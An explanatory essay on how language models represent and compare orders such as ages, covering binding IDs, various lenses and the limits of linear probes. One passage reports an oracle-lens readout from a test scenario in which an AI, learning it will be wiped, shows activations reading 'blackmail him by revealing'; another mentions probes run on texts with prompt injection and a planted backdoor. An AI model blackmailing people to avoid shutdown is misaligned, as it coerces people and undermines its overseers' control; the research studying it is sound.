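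For large language models, Geerts and colleagues had only behavioural evidence. They used puzzles from a generator introduced in *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) and told the models to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. The models had to answer yes or no straight away. In six of the seven models, the number line worked better than the circle, and its advantage was largest when the order in the prompt contradicted real sizes. The number-line prompt may have led the models to use positions, but one can't be sure without examining the activations.

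Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, suggest why a network would learn one method or the other. In their terms, a learner uses geometric inference when it reads the answer from stored positions, and algebraic inference when it works through the statements in front of it. They trained small transformers on 100 orders of the same items and varied how much more often some orders appeared than others. When a few orders dominated, the networks did well on those familiar orders and badly on new ones given in the prompt. When all orders were about equally common, the results were reversed. Across a broad range in between, the same network could do both.

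People called Ruth can be of any age, so a language model is unlikely to store a fixed position for the name and has to get the position from the text. This is easier with our text than with the puzzles, because our text gives a year for each person rather than a chain of comparisons, and the model could use each year as the position. None of the experiments in this section tests that case directly.

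### What the distance effect shows

People are usually faster and more accurate at comparing things that are far apart on a scale. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect, and they have found it in monkeys, rats and birds too. Noisy positions on a line would produce it. Suppose neighbours are one unit apart and each position has random Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one unit. The difference between two positions then has a standard deviation of √2, and the chance of a correct answer at distance d is

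Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 76% for neighbours, 92% at distance two and 98% at distance three. Chaining has the opposite effect, because more steps mean more opportunities for error. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of six succeeds only 74% of the time.

Russin and colleagues tested open language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on familiar orders, such as countries by population, with no comparisons in the prompt. They also tested them on new orders, where the prompt gave the ten neighbouring comparisons among eleven first names ranked arbitrarily by height. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the familiar orders and fell with distance in the new ones. Forty human participants, tested with pictures, also did better on distant pairs from an order they had learned and worse on distant pairs from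 new orders shown on the screen.

The reversal is surprising in the language models because they gave these answers without writing out any reasoning. The network processes all ten statements before it answers, so it could in principle have arranged the names on a line. Russin and colleagues speculate that the fixed number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence, or that a method for long distances is hard to learn.

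A distance effect can also arise without any stored order. In a series from A to G, a network might have learned only that A beats everything and G loses to everything, and guess on all other pairs. It would be right on 67% of neighbouring pairs, 75% of pairs at distance three and 100% at distance five, because distant pairs contain A or G more often. This is a realistic concern because the copying network of Geerts and colleagues did better on pairs with an end item, although it had no order for the items in between. Russin and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their tests of language models by analysing only the seven innermost of the eleven items.

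The absence of the effect doesn't rule out stored positions either, because very precise positions would give correct answers at every distance. Singh therefore measured how strongly the network preferred the right answer over the wrong one, and found that this margin kept growing with distance even when accuracy was perfect.

Even a clean distance effect shows only that items far apart are easier to distinguish at some stage before the answer. Finding out where the comparison takes place, and whether its result is ever represented separately, requires looking at the activations.

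### Do pretrained models use the positions?

Singh examined Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations for digits, months and adjectives of size, giving the model each word on its own. The correlation between rank and position along one of the main axes was about 0.81 for digits but only 0.41 for months, perhaps because December is next to January and a circle doesn't fit on a line. The directions for the three orders were almost at right angles to one another at every layer, so a probe for size would not find months, and we can't expect a general "comes before" direction that also works for ages. Singh stresses that these are correlations, which don't show whether the model uses the directions.

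*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) tested questions about real people, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Besides studying the yes-or-no answer, it used partial least squares (PLS) to look at the last token of each name for the values being compared.

PLS finds directions in the activations that go together with a known number. Let the rows of a matrix X be the activations for many people and let y be the column of their birth years, both with the averages subtracted. The first direction is

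v ∝ Xᵀ y

so a coordinate gets more weight the more its value varies together with the birth year. The method then subtracts what this direction accounts for and repeats the step on the remainder. Principal component analysis would instead choose the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not they have anything to do with age.

With five such directions, PLS predicted birth years, death years and latitudes from Llama3-8B's activations with an R² above 0.8, which means the predictions accounted for more than 80% of the variance. Of these three attributes, the study tested only birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with similar results. None of these numbers was in the prompt, so the models must have recalled them.

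To see whether the models use the values, the researchers changed the activation h at the last token of the second name:

h ← h + a v / ‖v‖

where a sets the strength of the push. In Llama3-8B, pushing along the first PLS direction changed the answers about births and deaths more often than pushing in a random direction did. For latitudes there was little difference. Llama was also close to guessing on latitudes, with 56% correct on the best prompt against about 75% for births and deaths. The intervention worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the effect peaked around layer 11 and was gone by about layer 16. In Qwen2.5, with 28 layers, it had two peaks, near layers 3 and 12, and also ended around layer 16.

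This supports the idea that the models compare recalled values, but the measure was crude because it counted every changed answer, whatever the direction. If we make Messi's birth year later, the answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" should sometimes change from no to yes and never from yes to no. Counting only the predicted changes would have been a stricter test. The evidence from Qwen2.5 is especially weak, because the model got at most 58% of the birth comparisons right, and less than 10% on some prompts. A rate that far below 50% suggests that it often didn't give a usable yes or no.

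After the middle of the network, changing the birth year at the second name no longer affects the answer, presumably because later positions have already copied the relevant information. They may have copied the year itself or the result of a comparison, since the second name comes after the first and the model could compare the two people there. The intervention doesn't show which.

Russin and colleagues followed this up in a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, using US states and their populations. They erased the direction for rank, rather than pushing along it, at every layer and every mention of a state. The model became worse at comparing states from memory, but it could still answer from statements in the prompt after writing out its reasoning. They then left the rank direction intact and disabled 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, choosing those that attended most to the relevant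 statements during reasoning. Answers after written reasoning became worse, while direct answers from memory hardly changed. The model evidently has two largely separate ways of comparing things, and only one of them depends on the stored positions.

The order given in a prompt can also conflict with the order a model learned in training. When the prompt's statements reversed the real order, the answers of models that responded directly often shifted towards the order learned in training. These models were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. A model may therefore represent both orders at the same time. If a text gives false birth years for two famous scientists, a probe might recover their true order while the model answers from the text.

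### Two lookups at once, or one after the other

Comparing two ages and answering a two-hop question, such as the spider question, both take several steps, but the steps depend on each other differently. In a two-hop question, which researchers also call composition, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in later layers. To compare two ages from memory, the model can look up both at once, because both names are in the prompt, and only the comparison has to come after the lookups.

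Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers to do comparison and composition tasks without writing out any steps. The networks learned both, but only when training continued long after they had fitted their training examples, a pattern researchers call grokking. On examples unlike those in the training data, they then succeeded at comparison but failed at composition.

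The order of the lookups suggests an explanation. A network stores facts in the weights of particular layers. For composition, it needs the facts for the second lookup in its later layers. If it has met a fact only on its own, never as the second step of a longer problem, it may have stored that fact only in earlier layers, where it is of no use once the first lookup is complete. For comparison, one early copy of each fact is enough:

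| | Comparison | Two-hop composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | Look up both ages in parallel | Find the intermediate entity |
| Later layers | Compare the ages | Look up a fact about that entity |
| Content between the stages | Two values | One entity |
| Unfamiliar combinations | Succeeds | Fails |

The explanation fits another of the study's findings. The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* reports that when the researchers made the layers share their parameters, composition did generalise to such examples, though slowly. Sharing makes every fact available at every depth, as the second lookup requires.

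The table suggests that comparison is no easier to read than composition, even though it generalises better. Composition has to pass a single entity from one stage to the next, and lenses are good at finding entities, whereas comparison passes two ages. The result of the comparison appears only in the second stage, and if the question is "Is Ruth older than Omar?", that result is already the output. There may be only a few layers in which a comparison result exists but is not yet an answer.

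The city prompt combines both structures, so if the model works in stages, it has to choose Ruth early enough to then look up her city. This should make the choice easier to find than in a plain comparison. The lookup is also easier than in the spider question, because the city is in the text and the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights.

In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 was poor at comparing attributes of two entities without writing out its reasoning, even when it could recall both attributes perfectly, according to slides by Wang and colleagues. Models have improved greatly since, but the finding is a reminder that a model may not be able to compare two values even when both can be read out of it.

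### New names in a frozen model

If a model can already compare numbers, it may be able to order new things as soon as they have suitable positions. *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. The researchers added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, froze the existing weights, and trained the new tokens' embeddings on yes-or-no questions about which token was smaller.

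When Llama was trained only on true statements about neighbours, it mostly learned to say yes. It accepted 97–99% of the correct statements about more distant pairs, which alone would look like nearly perfect transitive inference, but it also accepted 99% of the statements that had two neighbours the wrong way round.

When the training data also included false statements, accuracy on distant pairs became meaningful and rose with distance:

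| Places apart | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 56% |
| 5 | 65% | 58% |
| 7 | 76% | 64% |
| 9 | 90% | 94% |

For comparison, Shaki and colleagues put the premises in the prompt and used ordinary letters as items, and Llama got fewer than 40% of such questions right at every distance. But the advantage of the trained embeddings may be partly an artefact. The false statements seem to have included distant pairs in reverse. If so, the model could answer some test questions by reversing a trained statement.

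Averaged over ten training runs, the new embeddings lay along a curve in the right order, much like Llama's own embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 99. The pattern wasn't visible in single runs, although accuracy was about the same. A readout that relies on finding a tidy line in one model could therefore miss an order the model can use.

Training changed only the embeddings, so any information about the new order must be in them. This may mean that the model learns the relation mostly by learning each item's place in the order, and that when asked, it only applies a comparison it already knows. Shaki and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The frozen layers still have to combine the two embeddings to answer, so some comparison, however simple, must happen then.

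### Where a readout should look

The accounts lead to different expectations about what is in the activations and where:

| If the model… | a readout should find… | at… |
|---|---|---|
| learned each person's position in training | a rank or birth year for each person | the names, from the earliest layers |
| memorised the answer for this pair | a comparison result for this pair only | positions after both names |
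| looks up both ages and then compares them | two years, and later their signed difference or the older person | the names first, then the second name or a later token |
| works through statements step by step | conclusions such as "Ruth is older than Lena" | successive layers, or the written reasoning |

Attention can only reach backwards. At "Ruth" in the city prompt, "The older of Ruth and Omar was born in the city of", the model has not yet read which person to compare her with. The result of the comparison therefore cannot exist before "Omar", unless the model already ranked all three people while reading the text before the question.

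The result of the comparison must take effect between "Omar" and the last token. In the 7–8B models, changing a birth year at the second name stopped mattering around the middle layers, so those layers are the most promising place to search, from "Omar" to the end of the prompt. A probe could recover the signed difference there even if the model had only copied the two years, because the probe could do the subtraction itself. Finding that the model represents Ruth there as the person whose city it is about to retrieve would be harder to explain without a comparison.

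## Why does a list of active concepts not say who is older than whom?

Suppose we apply a lens to the city prompt, "The older of Ruth and Omar was born in the city of", somewhere after "Omar", and the top words are "Ruth", "Omar" and "older". This list fits "Ruth is older than Omar" and "Omar is older than Ruth" equally well. It would also fit a model that has read the three words without comparing their ages.

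Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the J-lens. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present, but not how they are related. The researchers think it plausible that the model adds structure by "composing concepts into relations, assigning them roles", which a flat list can't show. The list is flat because they define the content the J-lens reads as a sum of a few word directions, typically about 25, each with a non-negative weight.

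The J-lens can also only show concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", the term for hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that the two belong together. Adding more words and phrases to the vocabulary would fix this, but the readout would still be a list that doesn't show how the concepts are related.

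A flat list of active concepts can convey some relational answers more easily than others. If the answer is a single name, the list would be informative if "Ruth" ranked far above "Omar" just where the model needs the older person. A comparison such as "Ruth is older than Omar" is harder to read from the list because it gives each person a different role. The weights on the concepts could in principle express those roles, with the older person always stronger, but we would first need evidence that the model uses them that way, since "Ruth" might also be stronger because the text mentions her more often.

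### Adding vectors loses the relation and multiplying them keeps it

Binding is the information that says which attribute or role belongs to which entity. Vectors with two coordinates are enough to show how it gets lost. Let

Ruth = (1, 0), Omar = (0, 1), older = (1, 1), younger = (1, −1)

If the model represents a situation by adding up the concepts in it, the sum is (3, 1) whether Ruth or Omar is older, because the order of addition doesn't change the result.

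The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy in 1990. Each role vector is multiplied by the vector of whoever fills the role, and only then does one add. The product, written ⊗, contains every coordinate of one vector times every coordinate of the other:

a ⊗ b = (a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁, a₂b₂)

If Ruth is older, the representation is older⊗Ruth + younger⊗Omar, which is (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, −1). If Omar is older, it is older⊗Omar + younger⊗Ruth, which is (0, 1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, −1, 0).

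| Older person | Sum of the concepts | Sum of the role-filler products |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (3, 1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Omar | (3, 1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) |

To find out who is older, we split the four numbers into two pairs, multiply each pair by the matching coordinate of "older", and add the results. When Ruth is older, the sum is 1·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (2, 0), twice the vector for Ruth. When Omar is older, the sum is 1·(1, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (0, 2), twice the vector for Omar.

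A word-by-word lens would not show who is older. The J-lens averages over many contexts, and Ruth would be the older person in some and the younger in others. A reasonable guess for her word direction is therefore the sum of both cases, older⊗Ruth + younger⊗Ruth = (2, 0, 0, 0). Omar's would likewise be (0, 2, 0, 0). The lens scores a word by multiplying its direction by the activation, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. Ruth and Omar each score 2 in both rows of the table.

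The relation is still linearly decodable. The direction (1, 0, 1, 0), which is older⊗Ruth, gives a score of 2 when Ruth is older and 0 when Omar is. A linear probe trained on the right labels could find this direction, but the lens has no entry for it because no vocabulary word means "Ruth as the older person".

A real model is unlikely to store such products in full. With 5,120 coordinates in the residual stream, one product would take up more than 26 million numbers, so the model would have to compress the products or bind things in some other way. A transformer already keeps Ruth and Omar in separate vectors, at separate tokens, so it can simply label them instead.

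### Labels that tie a fact to its owner

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found labels of this kind and called them binding IDs. In their main task, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the activations at a name and at a country are sums:

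name: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the person e, f_A(a) represents the country a, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) mark them as pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same k as Bob.

Addition works here because Alice and Bob have separate activations. If we added those activations together, we could no longer tell which label belonged to whom. Lenses have difficulty with this binding because they read one position at a time, and the binding is a match between two positions.

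Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on LLaMA-30b by estimating the difference between the labels of the two pairs and using it to exchange them:

| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of labels made the model give each person the other's city, and exchanging both made the errors cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence for the hypothesis because it predicts the pattern in all four rows.

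The labels also partly transfer between tasks. On the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, labels taken from the same task gave 88%, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and labels from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, but also a question-answering task on which the model binds differently.

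In our example, Ruth, 1931 and Lima would share one label, and Omar, 1958 and Paris another. The model could use these labels to match each person to a year, which it needs to do for the comparison, but the labels would not show which year is earlier.

### Order of mention is not order of age

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined what the labels contain, using texts such as one that puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a subspace, a small set of directions, that mainly encodes whether an item came first, second or third. Moving an activation along it made the models tend to bind Box Z to the stone instead of the coffee. They call this information the ordering ID. It gives the order in which things appear in the text, whether or not the text relates them to each other.

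Our text introduces Ruth, Lena and Omar from oldest to youngest, so their ordering IDs match their age ranks. A readout that picked up only the order of mention would get every comparison right. To test whether a readout tracks age, researchers have to vary the order in which the text introduces people.

A lens may also miss a selected entity because the model can refer to it by an ordering ID instead of a name. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, by jackransome, describes a 2025 experiment by Prakash and colleagues on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The prompt says that two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and asks what the person introduced second believes is in a container. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token, at certain layers, with the one from a second prompt. That prompt asked the same question but used different drinks and introduced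 the people in the opposite order, so the person in question came first. The model then answered with the drink of the first person in its original prompt. This suggests that the transplanted activation specified something like "whoever came first", rather than a drink or a name, and that the model used it to look up the answer.

A model might do the same with the city prompt, storing its choice as "the person introduced first" and then retrieving that person's city without activating a direction for "Ruth". The lens would then show no selected entity even though the model had selected one. This is speculative, since the restaurant question names the person it is about, so the model doesn't have to compare people.

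In a follow-up on Qwen3-14B with up to six people, jackransome found that linear probes could read each person's place in the order from the name token with 98% accuracy. But exchanging the three main probe directions between two names didn't change the model's answer at any layer tested. The blogger then used gradient descent to search for three directions that would change the answer when exchanged, and these redirected it 86% of the time on new prompts. The blogger calls the results preliminary, and they cover only one model and one kind of story. They suggest that a model can hold several records of the same order and use only some of them.

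Models also use more than order of mention to retrieve a bound item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for items near the start or end of the text but became unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. A tool that reads only ordering IDs would therefore miss part of the binding.

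The format in which a model represents a fact may also affect how clearly a lens shows it. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models represent the same fact about a person differently depending on whether the text is discussing that person now or did so earlier. When the researchers asked direct questions, the model could access only the format for the current person. If this applies to our prompt, a lens might show Omar's attributes more clearly than Ruth's just because the prompt mentions him last.

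### When the relation itself connects two people

Binding IDs connect a person to a country or a drink. Relations between two people are closer to the question of who is older. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied such relations in small transformers trained from scratch. The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations such as "husband" and "daughter". For half of the families, the data omitted who the fathers and mothers were. A model could work this out from the remaining facts, since the husband of a child's mother was always the father.

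Every model learned its training facts perfectly, but many failed on the missing ones. This is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is the parent of B" can't infer "B is the child of A". With enough weight decay, which Singh's networks also needed to form a line, some models got almost all of the missing facts right.

Kim and colleagues took one model of each kind and compared three probes. With s as the activation for the first person and o as the activation for the second, the probes were

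linear: o ≈ W s + b
translational: o ≈ s + v
bilinear: score = sᵀ M o

W, b, v and M are specific to each relation. The linear probe is the affine map from the earlier discussion of musicians and their instruments, and its o is the activation from which the model predicts the second name. The bilinear probe takes both people as input and should give 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Written out, its score is

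sᵀ M o = Σ M_ij s_i o_j

A bilinear probe computes a weighted sum of all the products in s⊗o, so it is a linear probe applied to a product of two activations. The same kind of product preserved the relation between Ruth and Omar above.

In the model that could infer the missing facts, the accuracy of the bilinear probe peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9 of 12. The other two probes stayed near or below one third, the accuracy of picking at random from the three family members who fit the relation. In the model with the reversal curse, all three probes did badly. The matrices also behaved like relations, in that transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

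For age, we can write down such a matrix ourselves. Suppose each person's activation includes the pair (year, 1), and let M have the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Then

sᵀ M o = year(o) − year(s)

For Ruth and Omar, the score is 1958 − 1931 = 27, and a positive score means the first person is older. The transposed matrix tests whether the first person is younger. It gives −27, which correctly means that Ruth is not younger.

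But the score is only the difference between the two birth years, which a linear probe can also compute. Marriage, unlike age order, can't be derived from two numbers, so the poor results of the linear and translational probes on families don't imply that the same probes would fail on ages. A bilinear probe, like a linear one, could succeed on ages even if the model had never compared two people's ages.

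That objection is weaker for the families. The same probe failed on a model that had memorised its facts, so success seems to depend on how the facts are organised in the model. The probe results also correlated with behaviour. When Kim and colleagues edited models to give a woman a different husband, those with higher bilinear accuracy were much better at updating related facts, such as who the children's father was (R² = 0.94). They leave open whether large language models trained on ordinary text have the same structure.

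### Reading out whole propositions

Since binding IDs link separate positions, a readout could use them to assemble statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a method and tested it on Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer model. It works in three steps:

1. Four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine the activation at every token in layer 20. Each returns a value, such as "Laos", or nothing.
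2. A similarity score measures how well the binding information at two tokens matches.
3. Each country, occupation or food goes to the name with the highest score, which gives propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They measured success with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions found in both the readout and the truth, divided by the number found in either. If the text supports six propositions and the probe returns five of them plus one false one, the index is 5/7, or 71%. Invented and missing propositions both lower the score. On the harder texts, the probes came within 10% of a benchmark obtained by prompting the model.

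They also used texts where prompt injection, a planted backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly. In all three settings, the propositions read from the activations were more faithful to the text than the model's own answers, so the method does more than recover the model's output. But the text states or directly implies every proposition in these tests, so the method succeeds by restating the prompt.

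Feng and colleagues' method can't express "Ruth is older than Omar". Each of its three relations connects a name to something that isn't a name, and the kind of value determines the relation, so a country always means LivesIn. A high similarity score between two names might show that they belong together, but not who is older. Feng and colleagues mention role-filler binding as an extension for future work. Even without that extension, one could add a probe for birth years and extract BornIn(Ruth, 1931) and BornIn(Omar, 1958), but the researcher, not the model, would then be comparing the years.

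An older method allowed relations between two things. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied the models BART and T5 on text adventures. The researchers wrote each candidate proposition as a sentence, for example that one object is in another, and used the model's own encoder to turn it into a vector for the probe. This input can distinguish a relation from its reverse because word order affects a sentence's meaning. However, the researcher has to supply the candidates, and an object's location in a game is a different kind of fact from the result of comparing two numbers.

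### Adding phrases to the lens

The vocabulary limit is easier to overcome. To build what they call a template lens, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that each stop just before a particular word or phrase would naturally follow. They ran their model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position. The direction for a word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for w and μ is the average over all the words. The matrix Σ describes how activations vary in general, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot anyway. λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The direction for Tchaikovsky that changed an answer from "Russian" to "German" came from this method.

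The comparison of the J-lens and the template lens used 126 multi-hop prompts, each with a hidden word of one to four tokens. The J-lens found single-token words well but got much worse as the words became longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. For instance, the J-lens showed "phot" where the template lens showed "photosynthesis".

It also produces errors that the J-lens largely avoids. It sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step, which would be a serious problem for the city prompt. A small set of words ranks high on many texts that seem unrelated to them, and Gurnee and colleagues filter these words out. In the final layer, the model's next word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

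A public version for Qwen3.6-27B, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, comes without accuracy figures. It has 13,174 entries, or 13,731 with an additional set of phrases. The entries include phrases such as "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means", which each name a single thing or idea rather than a relation between two people.

We could add "Ruth is older than Omar" to the list as an entry, which would specify who is older, but a hundred people would require 9,900 such entries for this one relation. Each entry's direction comes from the moment before the model would produce the phrase, so the directions for "Ruth is older than Omar" and "Omar is older than Ruth" might differ mostly because the phrases begin with different names. Comparing "Ruth is older than Omar" with "Ruth is younger than Omar" would be better, since both begin with "Ruth".

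The oracle lens, another method by Gurnee and colleagues, doesn't need a fixed list of phrases. One model learns to turn any phrase into a direction like those of the template lens. A second model, the oracle, then learns to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation as closely as possible. In tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the activations, after the same kind of rescaling as in the template lens.

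In one test scenario, an AI system learns from company emails that it will be wiped and that an executive is having an affair. At a routine word in an email's sign-off, the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These phrases have a verb and an object, so they show more about who does what to whom than the J-lens's "black" does. But they don't name the blackmailer, and "him" is clear only from context. The output is still a flat list that preserves only the relations within each phrase.

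At most positions, the oracle lens produces likely continuations of the text, but at others, such as full stops and line breaks, it produces comments on the situation. Continuations sampled from Haiku itself at those positions contained no such comments, so the comments don't seem to be ordinary next-word predictions, though they may still be inaccurate.

### Descriptions in full sentences

Sentences can express any relation, and several methods translate activations into sentences. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it, then lets the model continue the text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, so one could ask it who is older. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One describes the activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from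 that description alone.

Gurnee and colleagues say that such methods can express relationships the J-lens can't, but that they need far more resources and are more likely to confabulate, meaning to make statements with no basis in the activation. They don't give a rate of confabulation or compare a relation with its reverse. The autoencoder particularly concerns them because its two models learn together, so the describing model can include invented details and the reconstructing model can learn to use them. They suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less, because the model that converts phrases into directions is fixed before the oracle's final training, but they haven't measured the difference.

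A true description of an activation can still mislead us about whether the model under study compared two people. If the activation contains both birth years and whom they belong to, a capable describing model can do the comparison itself and write "Ruth is older than Omar". That sentence would be correct and based on the activation, but the model under study might not have compared anyone. If the original text includes the fact that Ruth is older, the description may also just be repeating it. To rule that out, the text should give only birth years, as ours does.

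With natural language autoencoders, we can check whether the activation supports the direction of a relation by swapping names. Given a description in which Ruth is older than Omar, we exchange the two names and give both versions to the reconstructing model. If the original doesn't reproduce the activation better than the swapped version, we have no reason to believe the description about who is older.

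## If a probe can predict who is older, has the model worked it out?

Suppose we train a linear probe on activations from many prompts like ours, and it correctly predicts who is older on new prompts. The answer is then linearly decodable, but the model may not have compared their ages. The probe could be making the comparison itself, since comparing two birth years takes very little computation.

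### The probe can do the subtraction

A linear probe can compare two birth years itself, whether it uses both people's activations side by side or only the activation at the last token. In the second case, the model only has to bring both years to that token, with the first person's year along a direction u₁ and the second person's along a direction u₂. With the weights u₂ − u₁ and a suitable constant, the probe's score for Ruth, born in 1931, and Omar, born in 1958, is 1958 − 1931 = 27, which is positive because Ruth is older. Training on the right labels leads the probe to these weights or similar ones.

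The years don't have to be very precise either. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* reached an R² above 0.8 for them. If we assume exactly 0.8, Gaussian birth years and independent errors for the two people, the predicted difference has the correct sign for

1/2 + arcsin(√0.8)/π ≈ 85%

of random pairs, compared with about 75% for Llama3-8B's own answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers fitted their method after filtering out comparisons the model got wrong. Still, a probe could plausibly compare ages better than the model it reads from.

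One check is to train a separate probe to predict each person's birth year, subtract one prediction from the other, and see whether a probe trained directly on "who is older" does better. If it doesn't, we have no reason to assume that the model made the comparison. A clear advantage would suggest that the activation contains something beyond what the year probes recover, but a small one might only mean that the direct probe was trained on the question being tested.

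*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested whether probes could decode many quantities from three models doing sums, and they succeeded in 89% of 1,620 candidate cases. But the directions for most pairs of quantities were more closely aligned than expected by chance, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits. A successful probe for one quantity may therefore be detecting another.

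Darade and Thorat (*Represented Is Not Computed*, 2026) give an example of a model that apparently did not use a quantity that probes could decode from it. They trained small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The formula is ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B, so the natural steps are to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. At the token for D, linear probes recovered B^D perfectly and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, so the network appears to follow the formula.

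If the output positions read the quotient from that token, the answer should change when the researchers replace what those positions read there with what they would read in a prompt with a different N. The answer didn't change when the replacement came from a prompt with a different N or B, but when it came from one with a different D, the answer changed to match in 99.8% of cases. The output positions were therefore getting only the digit position from that token, although the quotient was there too. Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the network computes the quotient again at the output positions, so their result only covers reading it from that token.

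### One score per person is enough

A probe may not need birth years to predict who is older. For example, 100 real people with fixed ages form 4,950 pairs, and a probe that recognises the names can get every pair right by learning only 100 scores, one per person, as in the rank account. The probe then learns the order from the training labels and gets only the names from the model.

The usual random split doesn't prevent this. If we train on 80% of the pairs and test on the rest, each person appears in about 79 training pairs, which is more than enough to place them in the order. As in the networks of Cheng and Lippl, scores, unlike memorised answers, carry over to new pairs. Success on new pairs therefore shows only that the probe has learned more than a lookup table, not whether the model encodes anyone's age.

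The remedy is to split the data by person. Using 80 people for training and 20 for testing gives 3,160 training pairs and 190 test pairs. The 1,600 pairs with one person from each group should be left out, because one person's age rank helps predict who is older. Someone older than 90% of people is probably older than a stranger too, and guessing this way is right 75% of the time on average.

Even when tested on people left out of its training, a probe can still subtract one birth year from the other, since the directions for birth years should work for new people as well. It could also learn that people with names like Ruth tend to be older than people with names like Kayla. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a similar problem in grammar, where a probe that seems to read a word's grammatical category may only be recognising the word.

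### Naming the older person can be harder for a probe

So far, the probe has predicted a comparison result, which is whether the person named first is older. Now suppose it should predict the selected entity, which is the older person. We write many texts about Ruth and Omar, varying their birth years and the order of their names in the prompt. Let s be 1 if Ruth's name comes first in the prompt and −1 if Omar's does. Let d be 1 if the person named first is older and −1 otherwise.

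| Named first | s | Older | d | sd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | Ruth | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth | 1 | Omar | −1 | −1 |
| Omar | −1 | Omar | 1 | −1 |
| Omar | −1 | Ruth | −1 | 1 |

Ruth is older exactly when sd = 1. Suppose a linear score a·s + b·d + k were positive in the two rows where she is older and negative in the other two. The scores in the first and last rows, where she is older, add up to 2k, so k would have to be positive. The scores in the middle rows also add up to 2k, so k would have to be negative. No such score exists, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

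Probing for who is older seems to avoid the subtraction problem. If the activation contains only s and d, or s and the two years in order of mention, a linear probe can't predict who is older. So if the probe succeeds, the model must have combined the order of the names with the ages.

But the argument depends on how the model stores the years. If one direction holds Ruth's year and another holds Omar's, whichever of them comes first, the difference year(Omar) − year(Ruth) is linear again, and its sign shows whether Ruth is older. The comparison result d is then the difficult target, because it is the product of s and "Ruth is older". So whether a probe's success is surprising depends on the format, which we usually don't know beforehand.

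### Products that no one expected to find

Linear probes can sometimes read such products even when the model has no evident use for them, as Marks reported in 2024 in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong forum discussion. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true, so sd = −1 is the XOR of our two features.

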